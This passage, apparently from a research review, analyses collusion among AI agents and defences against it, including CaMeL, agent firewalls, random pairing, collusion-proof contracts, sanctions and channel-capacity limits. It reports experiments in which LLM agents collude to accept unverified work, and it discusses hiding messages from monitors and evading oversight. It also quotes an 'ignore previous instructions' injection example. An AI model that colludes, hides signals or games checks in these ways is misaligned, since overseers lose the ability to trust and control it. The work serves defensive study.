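These methods need exact rules for which messages are valid and which are equivalent. The two encrypted messages above decrypt to the same m, and anyone can prove it. No such test exists for whether two ordinary sentences are equivalent. "The goods arrived late but complete" and "The goods arrived complete but late" report the same facts, but an approver might reasonably respond to them differently. A gateway that rewrites sentences may therefore change their meaning. Even if it preserves the meaning, the agents can still signal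 by choosing which true facts to mention. Paraphrasing, the nearest equivalent of a mediator for ordinary language, also has a drawback, discussed below.

Making the model deterministic wouldn't stop it from passing secrets through its wording. If the company fixed the model's random choices, each input would produce only one output, which the company could check by running the model again. But a colluding model could have learned to word its output differently for different secrets, and that output would still pass the check. In the poker protocol, by contrast, a player's move and the choices fixed in advance determine the message, so the player's private cards can affect it only through the move.

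Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider it unclear how to apply cryptographic protocols to agents that communicate freely. Designers of AI agents have so far taken the more practical approach of limiting which data each model receives and which actions the surrounding software allows.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, protects agents from prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping that an agent will read and follow them. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program, the interpreter (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

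Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay today's invoice from the paper supplier. The first model, called the privileged model, sees only this trusted request and does not read the invoice. It writes its plan as a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.

The interpreter then runs the plan. When it reaches the invoice, it gives the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and returns the amount and account number in a fixed format. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and keeps these labels as values move through the plan.

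Before every action, the interpreter runs a policy, written in ordinary code, that allows or blocks the action based on what it is, the values it uses and their labels. An instruction in the invoice to email the customer list to a stranger can't add a step to the plan. An attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return a false account number. The label would show that the number came from the invoice, and a policy that accepts only account numbers from the company's supplier register would block the payment.

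These checks are finer than those of an ordinary sandbox, which limits what kinds of action a program can take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In 22 others the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and in at least 17 a policy blocked the plan. They didn't run the tasks without CaMeL, so we don't know how many of the 22 failures were due to the small model alone. They expect a stronger model to plan better.

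CaMeL's labels don't prove noninterference. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that CaMeL's plans use a version of Python, whose error handling and other features make it hard to establish where information can flow. Whether a step produces an error can reveal something about the data, much as a locked file can in Lampson's example. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### Firewalls between agents

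CaMeL works best when the user's request contains enough information to write the whole plan. An agent that negotiates with another agent often has to change its plan in response to the other's messages. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for this case. In its scenario, a personal assistant arranges a trip, a home or insurance with a company's agent, which may try to extract private data or manipulate the assistant.

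Abdelnabi and colleagues reject detection as the main defence because the attacker can keep rephrasing a manipulative message until one version gets through. Instead, they restrict what the messages can express. A language model first converts each incoming message into a form that has fields such as room type, star rating and price per night, but none for flattery or urgency. An ordinary program then checks every field and deletes anything the form doesn't allow. It also replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" can't affect the assistant.

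A second firewall limits the personal data that the assistant receives. It might turn a home address into "the Paris area" or an exact age into "adult". The other agent's messages never reach this firewall, so that agent cannot influence it.

A language model derives the rules for both firewalls from example conversations. It learns the form only from honest conversations, since attacks could introduce fields that the task doesn't need, such as a full medical history. For the data rules, it also needs examples of attacks to learn where acceptable disclosure ends.

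Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report results from an earlier version, which had a third firewall that checked the assistant's actions. It reduced leaks of private data from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries from 45% to zero. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the current version, with two firewalls, on a benchmark of 864 attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 85% to 10%, and that of attacks meant to manipulate the assistant fell from 60% to 3%. The table shows what each firewall contributed in the travel tasks:

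| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Personal data only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Incoming messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. The firewalls did not make GPT-5 noticeably less useful, and its travel plans received slightly higher ratings with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, met somewhat fewer of its users' goals with the firewalls.

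About three quarters of the manipulation attacks that still succeeded used offers that were valid but not in the user's interest, such as unnecessary insurance add-ons. The firewall removed the sales talk but delivered the offer. The other agent can also enter a false price or rating, and the program that checks the fields will accept it if the format is right.

### What still holds when the agents collude

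CaMeL and these firewalls protect an honest agent from outsiders. CaMeL trusts the user's request and relies on the privileged model to turn it into an honest plan, and Abdelnabi and colleagues assume that the assistant is trying to serve its user. When two agents collude, both are working against the principal, so the measured success rates don't apply.

Some of the protection doesn't depend on the agents' honesty. The interpreter and the program that checks the fields are ordinary code, and they apply the same rules to honest and colluding agents. If a policy forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier register, it blocks such a payment even when two agents planned it together. An agent also can't pass on data that it never received and can't infer, so the firewall for personal data limits an assistant that works against its user as well as one that has been tricked.

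The privileged model is a larger problem because, if it colludes, it can write a harmful plan that breaks no policy. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, is a partial remedy that checks the order of steps in the whole plan before any of them runs. For the payment company, it could reject any plan that pays before the warehouse has confirmed delivery, but the company would still have to think of each such rule in advance. In a test with seven unsafe plans for responding to a computer security alert, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The plans were meant to show what CaMeL's rules could not express, so the difference is unsurprising.

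The message firewall would destroy signals in an agent's choice of words, but it only converts incoming messages. The assistant still writes its replies in ordinary language, so a company worried about collusion would need to convert messages in both directions. Under Lampson's rule, the company would also have to trust or confine the model that does the converting. The program that checks the fields partly confines that model, but the model could still signal through its choice of valid values.

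A closed form may also have a large capacity. The forms that Abdelnabi and colleagues generated have between 112 and 217 fields. An agent that is free to include or omit each of 112 fields can send up to 112 bits per message through that choice alone. The forms were meant to stop persuasion, and for that purpose this capacity hardly matters. To stop collusion, the designer would also have to make fields compulsory, shorten the lists of values and round the numbers.

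The payment company could go further and limit each request to an order number, an amount that its own software copies from the invoice, and one of 16 reason codes. The approver could only approve or reject, and the gateway would release all replies on the hour. The reason code would carry at most 4 bits and the reply at most 1. But if the requester can choose the sequence of ten requests, that choice can carry almost 22 more bits, so the gateway would have to sort the requests before passing them on. The invoice is also a message from the supplier, who may be part of the scheme.

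The requester could still use a reason code to mark an inflated invoice. Whether such a narrow channel keeps the harm small is discussed below. Some collusion needs no channel of this kind. The bidding agents in the haulage auction can keep prices high by watching the prices, which the auction can't function without. The approver in the payment company could approve every request, and the inflated invoices would go through even if the requester couldn't mark them.

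## The case for architecture: limiting what colluders can achieve

A company can also leave its agents free to talk but limit what they can gain from an agreement. Even if the payment agents collude in perfect secrecy, they can steal only as much as their permissions and the company's rules allow. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compare this approach to a shift in ordinary computer security from hunting for malicious software after it arrives towards default-deny rules and least privilege. Default-deny rules block every action that nobody has expressly allowed, and least privilege gives each program only the permissions its job requires.

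### Limits on permissions and actions

Separation of duties means that no agent can complete a sensitive task alone. The payment company already has one agent write requests and another approve them, but the two can get around this by colluding. If the company also gave a third agent sole control of the supplier register, the requester and approver would need that agent to collude too before they could pay money into an account of their own. They could still inflate invoices from a registered supplier, because that takes only the two of them.

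A cap works however many agents collude, as long as ordinary software enforces it. The daily cap of €10,000 in the earlier example still allowed thefts of more than €3 million a year. The company could instead reject any invoice that is more than 2% above the purchase order. If it orders €5 million of goods a year, inflated invoices could cost it at most €100,000. This rule works only if the agents can't write or change the purchase orders. It also blocks some honest invoices, for example when higher shipping costs add 3% to the total, so a person has to deal with those.

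Delays help with actions that are hard to undo. Suppose the agents steal €9,000 a day and someone discovers the theft after 30 days. If the company holds every payment for a week, it can cancel the last seven days' payments and save €63,000 of the €270,000. Unlike a cap, a delay saves nothing unless somebody notices the theft while payments are still on hold.

An independent check uses evidence that the colluders don't control, so a second approver that reads the same false invoice adds little. A warehouse worker who counts the pallets without seeing the invoice can reveal that goods are missing, but not that the price is too high.

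### Random pairing

A requester that always works with the same approver needs only one accomplice. The company can make collusion harder by running a pool of agents and choosing the approver for each request at random.

Suppose the pool has 50 agents and five of them collude. When a colluder submits a request, four of the other 49 agents are accomplices, so a random reviewer is an accomplice with a probability of 4/49, or 8.2%. If two reviewers must approve each request, the chance that both are accomplices is 4/49 × 3/48, or 0.51%. The chances rise quickly with the number of colluders:

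| Colluders among 50 agents | One reviewer, who is an accomplice | Two reviewers, both accomplices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 3.1% |
| 25 | 49.0% | 23.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

Random pairing helps only if honest reviewers can recognise an inflated invoice, because a requester who can fool them doesn't need an accomplice. If they can recognise it, then with one reviewer per request, a colluder in the first row gets about 11 rejections for every success. The company can act on those rejections without knowing that anyone is colluding.

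The requester also has to submit the invoice before it learns who will review it. Otherwise it can inflate only the invoices that go to an accomplice. It should not be able to withdraw a request and try again, because ten tries would raise its chance of drawing at least one accomplice from 8.2% to 57%.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness. If all 50 agents run the same model, and that model is disposed to collude with any copy of itself, every reviewer is an accomplice, so neither random pairing nor adding reviewers helps. Looking only at the expected number of colluders can hide this danger. If there is a 10% chance that the shared model is disposed to collude, the expected number is five, as in the first row, but the actual number is either zero or 50. Using models from different developers helps only to the extent that their dispositions differ.

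### Random assignment in peer review

Research on computer science conferences gives an idea of what is lost when pairing is random. Reviewer rings can escape detection software, but their members still need to be assigned each other's papers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to limit the chance of such assignments.

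Conferences typically score how well each reviewer matches each paper, based on the reviewer's past work and bids, and choose the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer can exploit this by bidding for one paper and against all the others. Jecmen and colleagues simulated this with data from ICLR 2018, an AI conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. The reviewer with the eighth-best match for a paper never received it without bidding and always received it after bidding this way. Even the reviewer with the 100th-best match received it more than a quarter of the time after bidding this way.

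Under the new method, the organisers set a maximum probability, such as 50%, of assigning any given reviewer to any given paper. An algorithm finds the probabilities that give the highest expected total score within those limits, then draws an assignment at random according to them. With a limit of 50%, the ICLR assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible score. Also keeping reviewers from the same group of 15 off the same paper did not lower the score further.

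The limit holds however a reviewer manipulates the score, which is useful because, as *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) notes, reviewers can also improve their match by choosing which publications to list. But 50% protects much less than the 8.2% in the payment pool. A lower limit sends more papers to poorly matched reviewers, and it may be impossible at a small conference. One conference in the study had 24 reviewers and needed three for each paper, but a 10% limit would have given each paper at most 2.4 on average. The payment pool doesn't have this problem because any of its agents can review any request.

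The 9.2% loss is in similarity score, which is only a rough guide to review quality. Jecmen and colleagues also leave open what to do about reviewers who happen to receive each other's papers and then agree to praise them.

Random choices can even correct for a fault in a model that nobody has found. Suppose a model should charge €2 per kilogram for shipping, but someone has trained it to give a false price at exactly 137 kg. A customer who wants the price for 137 kg can ask for the prices of 187 kg and 50 kg and subtract, which gives €374 − €100 = €274, the correct price. If the customer picks the extra 50 kg at random, neither question is likely to trigger the fault. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that methods of this kind can remove some planted faults that no efficient test can detect. These methods work only when the correct answers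 follow a simple pattern, such as a straight line, and there is no such pattern for whether an invoice is honest.

### Contracts that make collusion unprofitable

The company with two haulage firms has nobody else to pair them with, but it can change the rules of its auction. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. A mechanism is collusion-proof if the principal (here, the company) does as well when the agents (the firms) can coordinate as when they can't.

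*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) gives an example that fits the haulage auction. Suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between €7,000 and €10,000, and only the firm knows it. In one standard auction, the lower bidder wins and the company pays it the amount of the higher bid. Honest firms bid their costs, and the company pays €9,000 on average. If the firms collude, the loser always bids €10,000, so the company pays €10,000.

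Under Che and Kim's alternative, the company pays a fixed €9,000 to the higher bidder, which must hire the lower bidder and pay it the amount it bid. Suppose the firms' costs are €7,600 and €9,100. Their best bids are then €8,700 and €9,200. The second firm receives €9,000, pays the first €8,700 and keeps €300. The first firm does the work and makes €1,100.

The company pays €9,000 whatever the firms arrange in private, so in effect it has hired them as a consortium at a fixed price. Their joint profit is €9,000 minus the cost of doing the work, which is highest when the cheaper firm does it. That already happens without collusion, so they gain nothing by colluding.

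*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) helped to develop the theory behind this work, in which colluders keep secrets from each other as well as from the principal, and so find it harder to agree on how to share the gains. By Che and Kim's account, the 1997 paper showed that the principal can prevent collusion without loss if the agents' private information is independent. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) found that preventing it does involve a loss when that information is correlated. Che and Kim extended the first result to many more settings and showed that, with three or more agents, correlation is usually no obstacle either. Their method doesn't work for two agents with correlated information, such as two haulage firms whose costs are probably correlated because they buy the same fuel.

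The guarantee also assumes that the agents care only about their average profit. If the firms' costs are €9,700 and €9,850, the winning bid is €9,400. The winner then loses €300 on the job, and the other firm loses €400. Both have to accept such losses because the contract pays off on average.

The two haulage firms must also commit to the contract before they collude. If they could agree to stay away when costs are high, the company might have nobody to do the work. *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) examines bidders who collude on whether to take part. The auctioneer can still do as well as if nobody colluded when at least one bidder is honest, when there are several competing rings, or when the best auction would sometimes end without a sale. None of these conditions holds if the only two firms collude and the company always needs the delivery.

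Applying these results to AI agents raises further problems. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) points out that classical definitions of resistance to coalitions don't cover collusion that agents learn without communicating. The payment agents also have no money of their own, so the company can't make them bear its losses, as it could with the haulage firms.

### Fines and rewards for confession

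Fines can make collusion unprofitable too, but they require evidence. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines on language models running two firms that each chose how much of two products to make. In earlier experiments, such firms had often divided the market, each specialising in one product. A program looked for signs of this in the public record of prices, quantities and market shares. It first warned the firms, then fined them, and could finally suspend them.

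Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each set of rules, using six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of markets without sanctions and in 5.6% with them. A ban in the models' instructions made no reliable difference. The large drop is encouraging, but the experiment measured collusion by market division, which is also what the sanctions targeted. Firms that limited competition in another way could have avoided both the sanctions and the measurement. The firms also received a notice about their status every round, which may explain part of the effect.

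The program didn't have to read messages or prove an agreement, but it did have to distinguish collusive markets from competitive ones. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability of a sanction, S is its cost to the firm and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. This leaves out fines on honest firms. If honest firms sometimes pay fines as well, the deterrent is only the difference between the two probabilities, which the total variation distance limits.

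Suppose a haulage firm gains €1,000 per auction by colluding, and a test flags 7% of collusive auctions and 5% of honest ones. Colluding raises the chance of a fine by only two percentage points, so the fine must be at least €50,000 to deter it. An honest firm would then pay an average of €2,500 per auction in fines. If the two distributions are identical, no fine can deter collusion. Che and Kim's fixed price doesn't have this problem because the company never has to decide whether the firms colluded.

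Authorities can also reward colluders for confessing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes leniency programmes that offer immunity or a much smaller fine to the first cartel member to come forward with evidence. In principle, a colluder who confesses could expose even perfectly hidden messages by handing over the key, though agents that collude tacitly have no key to give.

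### Removing the reward and repairing the cause

Incentives work only if the agents respond to them. *Sticky Collusion*, published in October 2026, tested what happens when an operator changes the incentives after collusion has begun. It used a joint-task environment that Shi and colleagues had introduced shortly before in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*.

Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, but the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters. Rejecting is therefore the only verdict that follows the rules. However, an agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether its partner's work was correct, so accepting usually earns more points. An episode counts as collusive if both agents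 accept. *Sticky Collusion* reports that Shi and colleagues found such episodes in 94% of runs across ten models.

The new experiment ran on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For each model, it saved the histories of 15 pairs at the moment they had colluded twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

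| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, and agents told so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points for each acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped, and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to keep it going. The penalty was a weak test of deterrence because it only cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance. A larger penalty might have worked better.

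Erasing all of the agents' memory ended collusion once the reward had stopped, but erasing only the messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts failed to end it in eight of the nine combinations of model and erased part. Lampson's rule that a confined program should keep nothing between calls would therefore help.

Replacing one agent had a more limited effect. After the reward stopped, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. But the remaining agents still accepted it in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in half the GPT-6-Luna runs, all the DeepSeek runs and 13 of the 15 Gemini runs. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. Random pairing could have the same weakness, because if all the agents in a pool have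 learned from past rewards to accept unverified work, changing their partners mostly pairs colluders with each other.

The most reliable remedy was to repair the task. The experimenter removed the character limit so that complete logs could get through, then planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had previously colluded returned to proper checking without a monitor having to catch them first. In 45 tests per model, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek never accepted the faulty work, and Gemini accepted it twice.

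This success is partly due to how a violation was defined, because accepting work no longer counted as one once the complete log had arrived. The agents were also not very determined colluders. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log. The colluding agents told no lies in 60 answers, even though the partner lost 10 points when they answered truthfully. *Sticky Collusion* describes accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow, and treats its persistence as the problem.

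The payment company may have similar rules. For example, an approver that must verify a 40-page contract but receives only a short summary can either reject every request or start accepting summaries. Sending it the whole contract would remove the reason for the shortcut, but it wouldn't stop two agents colluding to steal.

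## Does limiting communication limit harm?

With the narrow form described earlier, the payment requester can send the approver at most 4 bits per request through its choice of reason code. In the note on the strategic confinement problem, Schroeder de Witt argues that such a limit may do little to reduce the damage, because a sender that understands the situation can use its few bits for whatever will do the most harm. If this is right, a designer can narrow a channel and still fail to protect the company, which weakens one of the main architectural defences.

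### One bit from a loan file

Suppose a bank's agent reads an applicant's loan file of 10,000 bits, then sends a routine notice to an agent outside the bank. A gateway allows only two wordings, so each notice carries at most one bit, or 0.01% of the file. A faulty program might leak an arbitrary bit, such as part of a street name, which would probably do no harm, but a colluding agent can predict whether the applicant will default and use the bit to send that prediction.

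The outside agent works for a rival lender. Out of every ten applicants, nine will repay and earn their lender €1,000 each, and one will default and cost it €9,000. If the rival lends to all ten, it breaks even. If it knows who will default, it can lend only to the other nine and earn €9,000, or €900 per applicant, while the bank loses its good customers and keeps the bad ones.

The bank could try to reduce the channel's capacity further by having the gateway replace some notices with a random choice between the two wordings:

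| What the rival receives | Capacity per applicant | Rival's average profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | €0 |
| Notices, 90% of them replaced at random | 0.007 bits | €90 |
| Notices, 50% of them replaced at random | 0.19 bits | €450 |
| Unaltered notices | 1 bit | €900 |
| The whole file | 10,000 bits | €900 |

For this purpose, the whole file helps the rival no more than the one bit. Replacing 90% of the notices removes more than 99% of the capacity but leaves 10% of the profit.

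The example favours Schroeder de Witt's argument because the rival earns nothing without the bit. If a default cost the rival only €5,000, it would already earn €400 per applicant by lending to everyone, and the bit would add €500.

### How the agents know what the bit means

A bit is useless to a receiver that doesn't know which question it answers. Identifying one of the 10,000 bits in the file would take more than 13 bits, which the channel can't carry. Schroeder de Witt argues that the agents don't need to send the question. Both know what a loan file is for and what a rival lender would want to know, so the risk of default is a focal point, and the channel only has to carry the answer.

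Schroeder de Witt largely accepts the objection that this is ordinary data compression with a codebook that both sides already have, but argues that it is dangerous because the agents can choose what information to keep based on the harm it does.

The agents also have to know which wording means "will default". The receiver could work this out over many applicants, because defaults are rarer than repayments. But one wording would appear in 90% of the notices, and a monitor with data on how often honest agents use that wording might detect the difference.

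Schroeder de Witt connects the argument to correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator picks a joint plan and privately tells each player its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring its instruction while the others follow theirs. The instructions can be very short, because the players already know the outcome of each combination of actions.

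Suppose a payment goes out only if two agents both release it, and a release by only one of them triggers an investigation. The agents want to steal €1 million on a day when nobody will check the accounts. One agent can tell the other "today" or "not today" with a single bit, which would also be enough to coordinate a theft of €10 million.

Game theory supports the claim that a short signal can select a joint action. The further claim that two language models would settle on the same harmful fact without discussing it has so far been argued but not shown. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which models converged on salient answers in coordination games, which makes this claim plausible, but describes no test in which models chose what to leak from a confidential file.

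### When a small leak does mean small harm

Schroeder de Witt doesn't dispute the limits on leaked information, which hold for any sender. But a designer who wants to conclude from a small leak that the harm is small must also establish at least one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact.
- The channel's capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

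A fixed program that computes a bill can meet the first condition, because it does not favour damaging facts over harmless ones. That condition is much harder to establish for a language model, because nobody has a complete specification of how the model will behave.

The second condition is hard to meet when both agents know a lot about the world. Even agents that share very little could get around it if the receiver can send messages back. The bank might limit its agent's notices to one bit but accept long documents from outside, and the receiver could use one of those documents to tell the agent which fact to leak.

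The third condition looks the easiest to check. The entropy of a yes-or-no fact is the average number of bits needed to convey it. If the answer is "yes" with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a default rate of 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. When the gateway replaces half the notices, the capacity falls below that, to 0.19 bits, so the bank meets the condition. But the rival still earns €450 per applicant, because an answer that is right 75% of the time is worth money even though the agents can't pass on every answer reliably. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. The designer also has to count every message about the same applicant, since three such notices could together carry 0.57 bits, more than the entropy.

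Someone may be able to infer the most harmful fact from a file that does not contain it. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes a user whose employer requires a new password that differs from the old one. If there are three possible passwords and an onlooker rules out one of them as the new password, the onlooker's chance of guessing the old password rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the user may still use the old password on another website. To apply the third condition, the bank would have to consider everything that someone could infer from its files.

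### What a limit on capacity still guarantees

Schroeder de Witt's note seems not to have drawn a published reply, but an older theorem limits how far its argument can go. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call it the Miracle Theorem in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. It implies that b reliable bits can multiply a receiver's expected gain by at most 2ᵇ, so one bit can at most double it. This holds whatever the secret is, whatever the receiver wants to do with it, and however the sender chooses the bits, so it also covers strategic senders.

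A receiver that doesn't get a one-bit message can toss a coin and act on the result instead. It will be right half the time, so it can expect at least half of what it would have gained with the real bit, as long as it loses nothing by guessing wrong.

Suppose the receiver has one try at guessing a random ten-bit password. Its chance of success is 1 in 1,024. One bit from the sender can raise this to at most 1 in 512.

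The rival lender is different because a wrong guess costs it €9,000. Its expected profit rises from zero to €900, which is more than double. The theorem still applies if €9,000 is added to every outcome so that none is negative, but it then shows only that the bit is worth at most €9,000. Short signals are therefore most dangerous when acting without them is risky, as it is for the two agents that would face an investigation if only one released the payment.

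Even where the theorem applies directly, the limit it gives may not be reassuring. Alvim and colleagues consider a list of 1,000 users' random ten-bit passwords, which contains 10,000 bits. Leaking one user's password takes only 10 of them. This multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing the whole list by 1,024, which leaves it negligible, but it also raises the chance of getting into an account with a single guess by the same factor, from about 0.1% to certainty.

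### How often a few bits are enough

Whether a small leak matters therefore depends on what the colluders want. One bit can reveal a likely default, a diagnosis or membership of a protected group. Copying a customer database or a product design takes many bits, so a low channel capacity gives real protection against it. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a sufficiently high continuous rate of leakage can compromise.

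Security researchers knew about the danger of short messages long before language models. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) describe a channel that takes one second to send the first bit, two for the next, then four, and so on. Its capacity is zero, because capacity measures the long-run rate, but it delivers a four-bit message in 15 seconds. They propose that designers specify, as well as capacity, how short a message they will tolerate, how quickly it may get through and how accurately. Schroeder de Witt adds that the communicating parties may choose the damaging message themselves, using knowledge they already share.

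A few digits can be enough for human bidders to influence a rival. In a US auction of radio licences in 1996 and 1997, USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod was the highest bidder. After USWest made a similar bid in another of McLeod's markets, McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester. The last three digits of a bid can carry about 10 bits.

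In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) found that six of the 153 bidders regularly sent signals of this kind or retaliated against rivals in other markets. These six won about 40% of the spectrum. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid about $2.50 for each person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34, or $3.58 without Sprint, which paid unusually high prices. On the third block, where there was more competition, the two groups paid almost the same average price. The evidence is circumstantial, and Cramton and Schwartz found almost no price difference in the markets where they saw signalling. They suspect that the threat of retaliation kept prices down elsewhere.

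The regulator later replaced free choice of amounts with a menu, usually of nine bids, so each choice carries about 3 bits. Bidders seem to have kept signalling without using the digits of their bids. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a 2006 episode in which Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile had never bid before and never bid again. Cavalier took back Columbia and stopped bidding in Hawaii. If this was a message, its meaning was clear from the timing and from what everyone knew about who held which licence.

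In 2008, the regulator hid the bidders' identities during the auction. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, apparent retaliations fell from 38 in the 2006 auction to 17. The licences and the bidders had changed as well, so the new rule may not explain the whole drop. But the result fits Schroeder de Witt's second condition, since hiding identities removes shared knowledge that gives a signal its meaning. Schroeder de Witt considers it unclear what tools could control what agents know in common, but anonymity is one such tool, at least in an auction.

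### Limiting actions instead

A harmful message does damage only if the receiver can act on it. If ordinary software rejects every invoice more than 2% above the purchase order, two payment agents can't get an invoice through above that limit, whether they share one bit or a thousand. A cap on actions therefore limits harm largely regardless of how much the agents communicate. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that designers should ask which coordinated actions remain possible and limit the worst that those actions can do.

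This works only for actions that the company controls. The bank can't stop the rival from making offers to its customers, but the bank can limit how many applicants each agent deals with. An agent with 50 applicants, for example, could bring the rival an average profit of €45,000 at most. The bank can also withhold information from the agent that writes the notices. Removing the credit score may not be enough, because the agent may be able to estimate the risk from the applicant's income and debts.

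### Whether greater capability favours the colluders

Schroeder de Witt also argues that the problem gets worse as agents improve. The skills that make an agent useful, such as planning, writing software and predicting what others will do, also help it set up a hidden channel and decide what to send. Overseers benefit from better models too, but Schroeder de Witt expects them to use those models mainly for monitoring, testing and narrowing channels. Colluders can respond by obscuring their messages, authenticating each other and saving their remaining bits for the most damaging facts.

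The cryptographic proofs support part of this, since they cover every feasible monitor that only reads the text. The rest is a prediction, and Schroeder de Witt does not measure how the balance between colluders and overseers shifts as both improve. Overseers could also use capable models for work other than monitoring, such as searching for gaps in the agents' permissions or turning part of an agent's job into ordinary software that people can check. That would reduce what colluders could achieve even if monitoring never improved.

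### Testing agents that authenticate each other

An overseer can no longer pose as a fellow colluder once the agents can authenticate their messages. Schroeder de Witt points out that authentication therefore improves security in one respect but makes the agents harder to examine. This tradeoff matters for proposals to give AI agents verifiable identities.

Digital signatures are the usual, well-established means of authentication, but they don't rule out every impersonation test. A company that runs both agents may be able to copy the requester, including its signing key, and use the copy for the test. Copying the requester is impossible if it belongs to another firm, and difficult if the agents have created a secret key that the company doesn't know about.

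When agents have never met, an overseer may also be able to pose as a partner at first contact. According to Schroeder de Witt, the recent method by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir lets two agents agree on a secret key without an existing system of public keys, but it doesn't protect them against an impostor. The older method by von Ahn and Hopper does, but it needs such a system.

Other active tests don't require the overseer to impersonate anyone. The bank could create loan files for fictional applicants, half of them safe and half likely to default, and pass them to its agent in the usual way. If the rival made offers mainly to the safe ones, the bank would have evidence of a leak without reading or forging any hidden messages.

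## Does collusion show in its effects?

Two payment agents can hide their messages perfectly, but they gain nothing until the company pays an inflated invoice. A monitor could therefore ignore the messages and watch the results, such as the prices paid, the goods delivered and who profits. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents hide messages to achieve something, so the value of a hidden message must eventually appear in what its receiver does. Schroeder de Witt, whose work underlies much of the case for architecture, is a co-author. The proofs about hidden messages don't contradict this argument, because they cover only monitors that judge the messages themselves.

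Watching results could help even when it catches nobody, because colluders who want to stay hidden have to keep their results looking normal and may have to give up much of what they hoped to gain.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues measure hidden content by what they call the steganographic gap. An auditor asks the suspected receiver a question, first without the message and then with it. The auditor does the same with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each reader's gain, G, is its score with the message minus its score without it. The gap is the difference between the gains:

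Δ = G(receiver) − G(trusted model)

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

Δ / G(receiver) = 1 − G(trusted model) / G(receiver)

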